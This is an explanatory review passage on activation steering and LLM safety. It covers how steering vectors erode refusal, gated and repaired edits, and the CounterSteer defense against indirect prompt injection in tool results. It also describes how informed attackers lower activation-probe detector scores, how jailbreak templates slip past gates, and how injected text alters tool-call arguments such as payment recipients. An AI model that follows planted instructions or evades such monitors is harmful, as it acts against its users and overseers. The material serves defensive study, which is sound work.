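Goyal and Daumé projected Qwen2.5 7B's activations onto the two directions in which they varied most. Plain harmful requests were far from harmless ones, but harmful requests with a jailbreak in front were much closer to them. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer prompts near the harmless ones also makes it more willing to answer the jailbroken requests.

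Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, describe the same problem as a shrinking safety margin. If a model refuses when a score w·h is high enough, adding αv to the activation changes the score to

w·h + α(w·v)

Always-on steering shifts every prompt's score by the same amount. Suppose the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. A plain harmful request scores 9, while the prop-knife question and a disguised harmful request both score 6. If steering lowers every score by 2, the model still refuses the plain request, which now scores 7, but answers the other two, which now score 4.

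This explains how an edit can pass the second test and fail the third. It also suggests why making w perpendicular to w_true didn't help much. Goyal and Daumé computed w_true from plain harmful requests, and a disguised request may have only a small component along it. If w_false contributes to the model's refusal of the disguised request, ablation removes that contribution.

With a less careful edit, the model answers more harmful requests even when they are stated plainly. Xiong and colleagues used 100 harmless instructions to build a compliance vector, the reverse of the kind of refusal vector that CAST uses, and applied it to every prompt. Steering reduced Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmless test prompts from 2 in 100 to zero. It also raised the share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, from 2 to 38.5 percent, an increase of 146 answers.

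### Steering toward supplied text

Goyal and Daumé found the same pattern with a different target. Systems that look up documents need a model to follow the document when it contradicts what the model learned in training. Goyal and Daumé steered models toward supplied text, then checked whether the models could still answer from memory when given no text or related text that didn't contain the answer. In one example, the question is who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, and the supplied text gives only the 1996 winner.

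Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave the document's answer 35 percent of the time when the document contradicted its memory. The five edits raised this by 17 to 22 points. Accuracy with no text started at 49 percent and changed by −6 to +3 points. Accuracy with a distracting text started at 46 percent and fell by 21 to 25 points, a loss at least as large as the gain. In Qwen, the ReFT-r1 vector lowered accuracy with a distracting text from 25 percent to 1 percent.

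The edits made the model take its answer from the text, as in their training examples. None of those examples included a text the model should ignore, just as none of the over-refusal examples included a jailbreak.

### Vectors that have nothing to do with refusal

A developer who steers a model toward compliance would know to test whether it still refuses harmful requests, but steering toward an output format can weaken refusal too. Xiong and colleagues also steered models toward writing answers in JSON, a format that software can read. In Llama 2 7B, the share of valid JSON rose from 61 to 74 percent, while harmful answers to plain HarmBench requests rose from 0 to 11.5 percent. The success rate of an automated attack that rewrites each request rose from 77 to 89 percent.

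This probably happens because the first few words of an answer determine whether the model refuses. Xiong and colleagues compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions token by token and found by far the largest differences at the start of the answer. An answer that opens with a curly bracket can't open with "Sorry, I can't", and once a model has started an answer that isn't a refusal, it tends to continue it.

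Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for a way to predict which steering vectors change behavior they were not meant to touch. They made contrastive activation addition (CAA) vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The attack success rate on 100 harmful requests rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50, depending on the trait.

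The cosine similarity between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction (the mean activation for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless ones) predicted the vector's effect on attacks better than the name of the trait did. For example, steering toward coordinating with other AI systems made the models harder to attack, which the trait's name would not suggest. Attacks became easier when the vector pointed away from refusal and harder when it pointed toward it. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the similarity explained 85 to 91 percent of the variation in how fast attack success changed with steering strength, compared with 2 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model. The published statistics imply only about nine vectors per model, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern repeats across three model families.

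The same similarity helps predict over-refusal. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights points toward refusal, and adding it made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. The self-awareness vector points away from refusal, and adding it made them refuse fewer.

One possible repair is to remove the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. Li and colleagues found that this shrank the average change in attack success by only 15 to 25 percent in the larger models. The refusal direction therefore causes only a modest part of the damage, even though it predicts the damage well. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, so steering can still affect the others after one is removed, and that later layers may rebuild the removed part.

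### Repairing the vector without a gate

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) searches for the direction whose removal restores safety. Its method is called CAST, for constrained ablation, but is unrelated to Conditional Activation Steering, which has the same acronym. It has no gate, so the corrected vector it produces still acts on every input.

The search starts from a random direction r̂. At each step it removes r̂ from the steering vector, stretches the result back to its original length, and adjusts r̂ to make the steered model refuse harmful requests more like the unsteered one. To measure refusal, it uses a short list of tokens that are common in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry":

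D = Σ p(s)·log(p(s)/q(s))

Here p(s) is the unsteered model's probability for the token s, and q(s) is the steered model's. If "cannot" has a probability of 0.8 without steering and 0.4 with it, its term is 0.55. If steering raises the probability to 0.9, the term is −0.09. Because the search minimizes D, it favors steering that makes the model refuse more than it originally did.

Two constraints keep such a search from finding a vector that makes the model refuse everything. On prompts that bring out the target trait, the model must produce nearly the same text with the corrected vector as with the original. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful, the corrected vector must not make the model more likely to refuse than it is without steering. Each constraint has a weight that rises while the vector violates it and falls once the vector satisfies it. When Li and Kasneci dropped both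 constraints in one Llama test, false refusals rose by 50 points.

They tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions: plain harmful requests, three jailbreak templates used in training, and three automated attacks not used in training. The table gives the average attack success rate, then the worst case, in percent.

| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
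|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Original | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all of the added risk, including under attacks that were not used to learn it. The corrected vectors kept 88 to 113 percent of the original effect on the target trait, averaged by model. Removing two, four or eight directions instead of one gave no better balance between reducing risk and keeping that effect in the case tested. A vector for shorter answers had raised Qwen's average attack success by 8 points, while the corrected version lowered it by 12 and shortened answers just as much.

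The correction didn't work everywhere. At a strength of 1.5, the corrected corrigibility vector still raised the success rate of attacks on Llama by 12.5 points under one jailbreak template, compared with 47 points for the original vector.

The repair also fixes only the damage it measures. Adding the original vectors lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and adding the corrected vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2 points. A gate that stayed closed on math problems would avoid this loss.

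It is doubtful that the repair would work for over-refusal steering. Li and Kasneci could separate the target trait from the damage because self-awareness is different from compliance, but over-refusal steering targets compliance itself. Their results suggest this would be difficult. The original vectors happened to lower Llama's false refusals on XSTest by 2.4 to 5.6 points, but after the repair the reduction was at most 1.8 points. The correction that restored refusal of harmful requests also brought back much of the over-refusal.

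### Side effects across 17 datasets, with and without a gate

Jailbreaks are one place to look for side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked more widely, using 17 datasets that cover harmfulness, hallucination, bias, social behavior, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgment. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters toward less hallucination, toward less bias and, as a test of how easily steering removes safeguards, toward answering harmful requests. They summarized the side effects of each edit in one number, called entanglement:

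entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all datasets outside the target)

Changes of +10, −10, 0 and 0 points on four datasets give an entanglement of 7.1. Squaring the changes keeps gains and losses from cancelling, so the measure also counts an unintended improvement as a side effect.

Steering changed reasoning least, with an average entanglement below 2 percent whatever the target. The largest changes, more than 10 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and around 5 percent in the other models, were in moral and political judgment and in social behaviors such as sycophancy and prolonging conversations. The usual checks on a steered model, exam questions and math problems, therefore test the abilities that steering is least likely to disturb. The direction of a side effect was also hard to predict. For example, steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and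 Llama's to the right.

Siu and colleagues then compared three versions of each edit. The standard version rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. The unrestricted version skipped this check. The conditional version also skipped it but applied the edit through a gate like the one in Conditional Activation Steering.

Comparing the conditional and unrestricted versions shows most directly what a gate adds. For harmful requests, the gate kept the full effect in all three models and reduced entanglement to near the standard version's level. For hallucination, the conditional version was generally more effective than the other two, with slightly more entanglement than the standard one. The unrestricted version often had more than twice the standard version's entanglement. The gate therefore allowed stronger edits without all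 of their side effects on other prompts.

The gate failed for bias. Siu and colleagues set its threshold using everyday instructions from Alpaca, and they think it fired too often because the bias questions closely resembled those instructions. It also failed in one hallucination test, where gated steering meant to stop Llama from contradicting supplied text left the model partly jailbroken, much more biased in its explicit judgments and worse at moral questions. The gate must have fired on many prompts unrelated to supplied text.

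### Whether a gate would have caught the disguised requests

The prompts in Siu and colleagues' comparison are easy for a detector to distinguish, because a question about a Wikipedia article doesn't look like a request for help with a crime. Goyal and Daumé found damage on prompts written to look harmless, but they did not test a gate.

A gate against over-refusal should fire on harmless questions that the model is about to refuse. If it mistakes a jailbreak for a harmless question, it pushes the model to answer. Mistakes are less dangerous with a gate that adds refusals, such as CAST. When CAST misses a jailbreak, the model runs unedited and may still refuse.

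Some of these mistakes would do little harm, because Llama already gave unsafe answers to 45 percent of the disguised requests. Most of the harm would come from firing on the requests it handled safely until the probe vector was added, about 30 in every 100. A gate that fired on half of those would lower the safety rate by about 15 points instead of 30. To keep the drop under 5 points, it would have to fire on fewer than one in six.

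The model's refusals suggest that this is possible, since it must have detected something wrong with many of these requests. But it also detects something wrong with the prop-knife question, which is why it over-refuses. A detector that only measures how close the model is to refusing can't separate these two groups of prompts, as the gate must, because the model treats them alike.

A detector could still work despite the overlap that Goyal and Daumé saw, because they plotted only two of several thousand directions and a detector can use the rest. AdaSteer is the best evidence for this, because in Llama it increased both refusals of jailbreaks and answers to safe questions that sound dangerous. But it did not do both in Qwen, and its tuning data included known jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé warn that such tuning may not protect against new ones.

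Where the detector reads activations also matters. Xiong and colleagues found that before steering, a linear probe could separate plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with high accuracy at every layer. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, compliance steering moved 61 percent of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58 percent. These percentages are rough because such maps distort distances, but a detector that reads activations after the edit would be classifying prompts that the edit has already made look safer. CAST avoids this by testing the prompt at an earlier layer than the ones it steers.

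For a formatting vector, a gate is a weaker remedy than repairing the vector. A developer who wants every answer in JSON has reason to switch the edit off only for harmful requests, which a jailbreak would be designed to disguise. The repaired vector doesn't depend on detecting those requests. A developer could also gate the repaired vector. The gate would spare unrelated tasks such as math, and the repair would limit the damage when a disguised request activates the vector. Neither Siu and colleagues nor Li and Kasneci tested that combination.

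## An always-on defense against prompt injection

Jailbreaks arrive in the user's message, like ordinary requests, so an edit that should act only on jailbreaks needs a detector. Indirect prompt injection arrives through a separate channel, the text that an agent's tools return. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out tasks, and it may follow instructions in a web page or an email as if its user had given them. Microsoft (2025) warns that attackers could use this to steal a user's data or act with the user's credentials. In June 2026, a researcher from the security organization OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

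The software that runs an agent knows which tokens came from a tool, because it puts them into the prompt between tags. The model does not reliably keep track of this. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to predict from a token's activation whether the token belongs to the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. For reasoning written by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the probes assigned an average probability of 85 percent to the reasoning role when the conversation was tagged correctly, 83 percent when the tags were removed, and 85 percent when everything was tagged as user text. The model seems to judge who wrote a piece of text by its style, so it can give a web page written like a user's message the authority of a user.

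*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) uses the software's record of where text came from to decide which activations to edit. It edits the activations at every token of every tool result, whether or not the result contains an attack, and leaves those at all other tokens alone.

### Subtracting a direction from tool results

The edit happens while the model reads its input, before it writes anything. At three layers, CounterSteer replaces the activation h of each tool-result token with

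h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd̂) / ‖h − ασd̂‖

The unit vector d̂ represents treating text as an instruction to follow, σ is how much activations normally vary along d̂, and α is the steering strength. The rest of the formula restores the activation to its original length.

With d̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and ασ = 2, the activation (2, 2, 1) first becomes (0.8, 2, −0.6). This reduces its length from 3 to 2.24, so CounterSteer scales it back to length 3, giving (1.1, 2.7, −0.8).

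The strengths are large, about 8 standard deviations in gpt-oss-20b and 12 in Qwen3 30B. The edit adds no measurable delay, and a prompt without tool results produces exactly the same output as it would without the edit. The edit also isn't applied to the model's own words, although the edited text still affects them through attention.

In the notation for gates, CounterSteer sets g to 1 for tool-result tokens and 0 for all others. This places it between editing everything and detecting bad inputs. The edit is constant over time but applies only to tool results, which the method identifies from the software's records rather than by guessing from content. It misses attacks in text outside the tagged tool results, such as a web page that the user pastes into a message.

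Two other methods also rely on the source of text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) edits the value vectors that attention retrieves from marked passages. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the model's architecture to separate data from instructions, applying a fixed rotation to the starting vectors of data tokens only.

### Five steps to a usable direction

Russinovich fits a separate direction for each model, starting with paired episodes in which the agent reads the same material with different versions of a planted instruction. The versions vary in how much authority the instruction claims and whether the user has told the agent to follow instructions it finds. The model follows some and resists others. For gpt-oss-20b, 24 samples with 24 versions each gave 576 episodes. Russinovich then averages the activations over the planted instruction and subtracts the average for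 closely matched episodes, so that the topic cancels out.

The second step computes the mean difference in activations between followed and resisted instructions at each layer. The third ranks the candidate directions. A good candidate is similar when fitted on separate parts of the data and predicts which instructions the model will follow at a level of claimed authority left out of the fitting.

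The fourth step tests whether the direction influences behavior. Subtracting it must make the model follow fewer planted instructions, and adding it must make the model follow more. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction raised attack success from 13.5 to 55.8 percent. Gemma 4 31B already followed every planted instruction in this test, so Russinovich could confirm only the effect of subtracting the direction.

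One rejected direction shows why this step matters. It separated attacks cleanly on new data, but steering with it left attack success at 29.9 percent, compared with 30.3 percent without steering. The LessWrong forum post *steering role confusion* describes a similar failure with directions taken from probes.

Each candidate must also pass a capability check, because an edit could prevent hijacking by making the agent do nothing. The edited agent must not fail to act on ordinary tasks more often than the unedited agent does. In the fifth step, Russinovich refits the surviving direction on the full set of samples, chooses a strength and freezes the edit.

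Each configuration then got one run on held-out tests. One rejected version had looked better than the chosen one during development, when it allowed 6.3 percent of one kind of attack and the chosen version allowed 12.6 percent. On held-out data, the rejected version allowed 16.7 percent and the chosen version 4.2 percent. That is only four successful attacks versus one, out of 24 cases each, but the rejected version also did worse on other held-out tests.

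### Results on five models

The first two result columns cover single tool results with planted instructions, and the ranges span different test sets. The next two cover AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out banking, travel and office tasks over several steps. Russinovich used 180 of its attack cases. The last column compares how many tasks an agent completed with and without the edit when there was no attack. All figures are percentages.

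| Model | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, CounterSteer | AgentDojo compromises, no defense | AgentDojo compromises, CounterSteer | Ordinary task performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98 | 0–13.5 | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 52–100 | 0–17.3 | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87–96 | 0–3.8 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81 | 1.9 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100 |
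| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100 |

In gpt-oss-20b, all 14 remaining AgentDojo compromises came from tasks in which the user told the agent to follow instructions in a document. In the 141 cases without such a request, compromises fell from 55 to zero. Russinovich noticed this pattern after seeing the failures, but sorted the cases by the user's request alone.

The ranges in the table leave out some weaker results. Without a defense, web pages that altered the details of Llama's actions succeeded every time, and Russinovich found no workable intervention strength that protected against them. In GLM, the success rate of one set of multi-turn attacks fell only from 94.8 to 78.1 percent.

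The figures for ordinary tasks also need qualification. Llama completed only about a quarter of the tasks even without the edit, so its score could not fall far. The 94.4 percent for gpt-oss-20b comes from a scoring method that ignores unusual spaces and dashes, and the original scoring gives 85.2 percent. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, GLM kept only 79 percent of its ordinary performance.

### Reading edited text

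The edit impairs agents most when they have to reason about what they retrieve, as they often do. Russinovich put questions from three standard tests inside tool results, so that gpt-oss-20b had to read them with the edit applied.

| Test | Accuracy without the edit (%) | Accuracy with the edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, math problems | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 81.0 | 70.2 |
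| IFEval, following instructions | 67.2 | 52.0 |

The loss on IFEval is partly intended, since the edit weakens the effect of instructions inside tool results. The loss on MMLU is more worrying because those questions ask only for an answer. Accuracy did not fall when the correct option came first, but fell by 9 to 12 points when that option came later. The model sometimes compared the later options badly and sometimes repeated the question until it ran out of space.

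The edit also made summaries worse. An AI judge compared summaries and messages that a model wrote with the edit to ones it wrote without it. Averaged over four sets of tests, the share judged equivalent was 7 to 9 points lower than when the judge compared two unedited versions. Russinovich also read examples and found factual losses.

Much of the harm to normal performance seems to come from the size of the added vector. Two random vectors of the same size harmed performance on ordinary AgentDojo tasks more than the fitted one did. With random vectors, attack success on the fitting data ranged from 0 to 48 percent, so some of the protection may come from disrupting the text in general. Reducing the strength lessens the harm but lets more attacks through. In Qwen, raising the strength from 12 to 14 standard deviations cut compromises from 9.4 to 3.3 percent but increased the loss on ordinary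 tasks from 5 to 20 points.

### With no detector to evade

Russinovich chose an always-on edit because it has no detector for an attacker to evade. A gated defense stops an attack only if the detector catches it and the edit then works. If the detector catches 90 percent of attacks and the edit stops 80 percent of those, the system stops 72 percent. If an attacker cuts the detection rate to 45 percent, the system stops only 36 percent. The same edit without a gate would still stop 80 percent, unless the attacker also found a way around the edit.

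CounterSteer still worked well on two models when attackers adapted to it. It reduced the success rate of an automated attacker that could try repeatedly from 67.3 to 17.5 percent on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0 to 18.8 percent on Qwen, but only from 37.7 to 30.7 percent on Llama. When the attacker knew the exact vector and strength CounterSteer used, 2 of 52 attempts on gpt-oss-20b succeeded.

Russinovich also replayed 2,018 attack texts that had succeeded in a public contest. None worked against the defended gpt-oss-20b, but only about 6 percent had worked without the defense, because they were written for other models. Russinovich ran no adaptive tests on GLM or Gemma.

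An always-on edit can still fail when an attack does not depend on the direction the edit subtracts. In another test of CounterSteer, the attacker could try 24 wordings on each of 18 samples. The attacker got gpt-oss-20b to call an attacker-chosen tool on 3 samples, and to change an argument in a legitimate call, such as the recipient of a payment, on 13. Without the defense, the attacker had succeeded on all 18. CounterSteer still lowered the success rate per attempt from 71 to 30 percent.

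### Why altered arguments get through

When an attack tries to alter an argument, it does not seem possible to predict from the tool result whether the model will comply. Russinovich trained probes to predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value. Probes on the planted text had an AUROC of 0.53, and probes on later parts of the prompt did no better. Probes at the point where the model wrote the altered argument had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.90.

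The model usually quoted the planted sentence in its own reasoning and then adopted it, about 1,300 characters into its output. CounterSteer does not edit the model's output, so Russinovich also tried steering that, along a direction fitted where the argument appears. On a held-out test, this reduced successful attacks from 5 to 4 out of 65, and the attacker with 24 wordings still succeeded on 11 of the 18 samples. The decision may already be final by the time a probe can detect it.

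The fitting examples may also contribute, because they differ in how much authority their instructions claim. CounterSteer cut the success rate of instructions that claimed authority by 65 to 79 percent, compared with only 34 percent for plainly worded ones.

Agents also need to use values from documents, such as the amount on a bill, so an edit that stops the model from obeying a document should still let it read those values, including false ones. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the user asks the agent to pay according to a document, the automated attacker still succeeded 46 percent of the time. Russinovich recommends adding a separate check on where each tool-call argument came from, but did not test the edit and the check together.

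### What other defenses cost

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *CausalArmor* against always-on defenses because they slow agents down and make them less useful when there is no attack. They prefer to clean retrieved text only when it influences an action more than the user's request does. CounterSteer avoids the delay but still makes agents less useful when there is no attack.

The strongest gated alternative in Russinovich's comparison was AGRI, introduced in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A probe reads the model's activations before each turn. If it detects injected text, AGRI starts the model's reasoning with a short warning. The intervention therefore adds text instead of editing activations.

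The table compares AGRI and CounterSteer with several other defenses. PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard are classifiers that delete suspicious tool results. CachePrune removes parts of the model's stored representation of the retrieved text, and spotlighting marks that text in the prompt. The tool filter limits which tools the agent can use. Each cell gives the percentage of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of ordinary task performance kept. The CounterSteer figures for gpt-oss-20b come from a separate run and differ slightly from those above.

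| Defense | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| CounterSteer | 9.1 / 90.6 | 7.2 / 94.1 |
| AGRI | 6.2 / 78.0 | 10.0 / 100 |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5 / 100 | 22.8 / 100 |
| PIGuard | 1.1 / 58.2 | 0.6 / 62.7 |
| CachePrune | 21.6 / 88.7 | not tested |
| Spotlighting | 42.0 / 92.5 | not tested |
| Tool filter | 0 / 10.9 | not tested |

In gpt-oss-20b, the defenses that stopped more attacks than CounterSteer lost 22 to 89 percent of ordinary performance. PIGuard deleted 56 percent of harmless tool results and lost 42 percent of performance. CounterSteer edited all harmless tool results but lost only about 9 percent, because the agent could still read them. The performance lost to a false alarm therefore depends on what the defense does to the text.

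SecAlign, which retrains the model, was the main exception. It kept about 90 percent of ordinary performance and stopped about as many AgentDojo attacks as CounterSteer. It also let the attacker alter arguments on only 1 of the 18 samples, though its training had covered the same styles of wording.

Russinovich does not report results for the CounterSteer vector behind a gate, so the comparison does not show how a gate would change them. Dong and colleagues tested AGRI's warning both with and without a gate. Averaged over their six models, attack success fell from 30.6 percent to 2.6 percent with the warning at every turn and to 2.7 percent with the gate. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 77.4 percent to 65.9 percent with the warning at every turn, but only to 75.9 percent with the gate.

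Those attacks did not adapt to the defense. Against the automated attacker, AGRI did slightly better than CounterSteer in gpt-oss-20b, with 14.3 percent of attacks succeeding, but much worse in Qwen, with 41.1 percent. Russinovich found that the probe often fired but the model followed the attacker anyway. Those failures came from the warning rather than the probe, so AGRI's results are weak evidence for removing the gate.

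### Other problems with a clear boundary

Restricting an edit by source works when the software knows where the risky text is and the model should treat all of that text the same way. Tool results mostly meet both conditions, because an agent should use them as information and rarely needs to obey them. The exception is when a user asks the agent to follow a document's instructions.

The source of the text is a less useful guide to when to intervene for most of the other problems. Harmful and harmless requests both come from the user, so their source can't determine when a refusal edit should apply. Mistaken objections and valid corrections also both appear in the user's message, which is why the medical system's gates opened for both. Hallucinated errors appear in the model's own answer, alongside its correct statements.

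Stored memories are a closer match to tool results, because an assistant's software knows which text it retrieved from earlier conversations. Editing the activations on those tokens could weaken the influence of a user's old opinions without altering the current question. But memories also contain facts that the model needs, as Sharma and colleagues found when they removed all memories. Editing would do less damage than deletion if the model could still read those facts, just as gpt-oss-20b could still solve math problems inside edited tool results.

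## Inputs and models that defeat the detector or the edit

A gated edit can fail in three ways. The detector may miss an input that needs correction. The detector may fire, but the edit may be too weak to change the answer. Or the detector may fire on so much harmless text that operators raise its threshold or add exceptions, which makes it miss more of the inputs that need correction. An always-on edit has no detector, so it can fail only by being too weak, though operators may reduce its strength if it spoils too many ordinary answers.

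CounterSteer, which is always on, resisted informed attackers well on two of three models, but Russinovich had no gated version to compare it with. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested the same refusal edit with and without a gate, which helps separate detector failures from edit failures.

### A refusal gate tested by an informed attacker

The main model tested, Falcon-Mamba 7B, is a state-space model rather than a transformer. It carries information from earlier tokens forward in a running state instead of looking back at them with attention. The other models tested were two transformers (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), a recurrent model called RWKV-6, and Zamba2, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers.

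A linear probe runs once, on the prompt. If it estimates a probability of harm above 0.5, the system adds a refusal vector at several layers throughout the answer. Each layer's vector is the difference between the layer's mean output on harmful prompts and its mean output on harmless ones, measured before the output is added to the residual stream.

The gated edit cut the success rate of one published kind of jailbreak on Falcon-Mamba from 98 to 5 percent. The always-on edit did equally well because the detector fired on every attack, so both methods applied the edit every time. But the always-on edit also made the model refuse 86 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 12 percent for both the gated and the unedited model. These harmless prompts resembled the detector's training examples, so this was an easy test for the gate.

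Bosco and Srinivasan simulated an attacker who knew the vector, the layers and the strength. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts. One attack succeeded, compared with 15 without the gate.

The gate did worse on Mistral. The table gives the percentage of 100 attacks that succeeded according to two judge models trained to recognize harmful text.

| Attack on Mistral 7B | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
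|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, no edit | 41 | 16 |
| Ordinary attack, gated edit | 18 | 5 |
| Informed attack, no edit | 42 | 16 |
| Informed attack, gated edit | 44 | 12 |
| Informed attack, always-on edit | not reported | 5 |

Bosco and Srinivasan trust ShieldGemma more here because Llama Guard tended to judge these answers by their opening words. According to both judges' scores, the informed attack removed most or all of the gate's benefit. Over three runs scored by ShieldGemma, attack success against the gated edit rose from 3.7 percent under the ordinary attack to 15.3 percent under the informed one, while the always-on edit held it to 2.3 percent. The informed attack lowered the detector's scores at some layers, so the gate applied the edit at fewer layers. The always-on edit is a poor replacement, however, because it made Mistral refuse 69 percent of the harmless prompts.

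When an attacker targeted Falcon-Mamba's detector, the detector went from firing on every harmful prompt to firing on none, and attack success rose from 6.7 to 95 percent. Researchers had already shown in 2024 that optimized inputs can fool detectors that read activations.

Setting the threshold to allow 1 percent false alarms on harmless prompts, instead of using a probability of 0.5, restored detection on all of these prompts. So did giving the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores instead of averaging over the prompt. The weighted detector also caught every prompt from a new attack aimed at it.

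A detector can fail even when the attacker doesn't know it exists. RWKV-6's detector fired on every plain harmful request, but on none of them when they were placed inside one widely published jailbreak template. A detector transferred from Llama also missed the requests in the template, so the problem was not a single badly trained probe. When Bosco and Srinivasan applied the refusal edit regardless of whether the detector fired, attack success fell from 19 to 8 percent.

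### When the detector fires but the edit is too weak

On Mistral, the detector fired on all three kinds of jailbreak that Bosco and Srinivasan tried, but the edit worked well against only one, cutting its success rate from 96 to 15 percent. The success rate of jailbreaks framed as fiction fell only from 96.5 to 81.5 percent, and that of role-play jailbreaks rose from 63.5 to 78 percent. The jailbreaks had the same success rates when the edit was always on. Earlier experiments found that steering toward compliance can make jailbreaks easier, and here steering toward refusal made role-play jailbreaks easier too.

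Many gated answers to role-play jailbreaks began with a refusal and then returned to the harmful request. On Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 such answers opened with a disclaimer, but 30 percent of the attacks still succeeded. Removing a second direction, which represented the assigned character, lowered the success rate to 17.5 percent. The same remedy failed on RWKV-6 and Zamba2.

The main results understate this problem because they come from answers of 64 tokens, or a few sentences. With 256 tokens, the attack success rate against the gated Falcon-Mamba rose from 5 to 17.5 percent for the first kind of jailbreak and from 30 to 55 percent for role-play. Most of those longer answers were incoherent, and none of the edit strengths tested both stopped the attacks and kept the text readable.

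An edit also needs some existing behavior to strengthen. Codestral-Mamba, a programming model with little safety training, rarely refuses anything. Its detector fired on every jailbroken request, but the edit did not make the model refuse at any strength below the point where its text broke down.

For refusals, a system can avoid a weak edit by printing a fixed message whenever the detector fires. Bosco and Srinivasan found that this stopped as many attacks as their gated steering did, so the steering added no protection of its own. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the unedited model refused 32.5 percent, the gated model 46.3 percent and the fixed-message system 47.5 percent. The detector fired wrongly on 21 percent of these prompts, and both steering and the fixed message turned most of those false alarms into refusals. A fixed message also works at any answer length, but it can't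 correct a toxic sentence or a wrong date.

### Detectors that recognize the wrapping

A jailbreak often puts a harmful request inside a template, which can be much longer than the request. Suppose a tester compares 100 plain harmless prompts with 100 harmful prompts inside a template. A detector that recognizes only the template would classify all 200 correctly. But it would also fire on a harmless question in the same template, and it might miss a harmful request in a new template.

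Bosco and Srinivasan tested whether each detector fired on harmless prompts placed in the jailbreak template. They first trained each detector on plain prompts only, then retrained it with both harmful and harmless prompts in templates. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts in the jailbreak template on which each detector fired.

| Model | Trained on plain prompts | Retrained with wrapped prompts |
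|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 78 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 0 |
| RWKV-6 | 0 | 0 |
| Zamba2, attention output | 100 | 0 |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | 100 | 100 |

The retrained detectors still fired on every wrapped harmful prompt, so in most models retraining did not weaken detection. At Zamba2's Mamba output, a linear probe could not separate wrapped harmless prompts from harmful ones even after retraining, which made the detector unusable there, although the refusal edit worked.

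A tester should therefore measure the detector separately on plain harmless, plain harmful, wrapped harmless and wrapped harmful prompts. A detector that responds to harm fires on both harmful groups and neither harmless group. Some of the test templates should be absent from the training data. RWKV-6 passed the check in the table, but its detector missed every harmful request in the other template.

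Plain requests can also mislead a detector through their phrasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from everyday instructions. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But a Llama 3.1 8B probe that scored 99.4 percent on data like its training data detected only 7.5 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

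Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by keeping the structure of each harmful request and replacing the harmful part, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe trained on AdvBench fired on 79 percent of the harmless versions of AdvBench requests, but on only 4 percent after the researchers also rephrased them. Words also affected the probes, which fired on 40 to 80 percent of the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are safe.

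A classifier that counts words and short phrases is a useful control. In Wang and colleagues' tests it was 84 to 100 percent accurate, so a high score on those datasets was weak evidence that a probe had detected harm. Bosco and Srinivasan used harmful and harmless prompts matched in structure and length. On these prompts, a classifier using only surface features reached an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance, while the Falcon-Mamba probe reached 0.99. A good result on matched prompts doesn't replace the wrapping test, because both prompts in a pair can lack a template.

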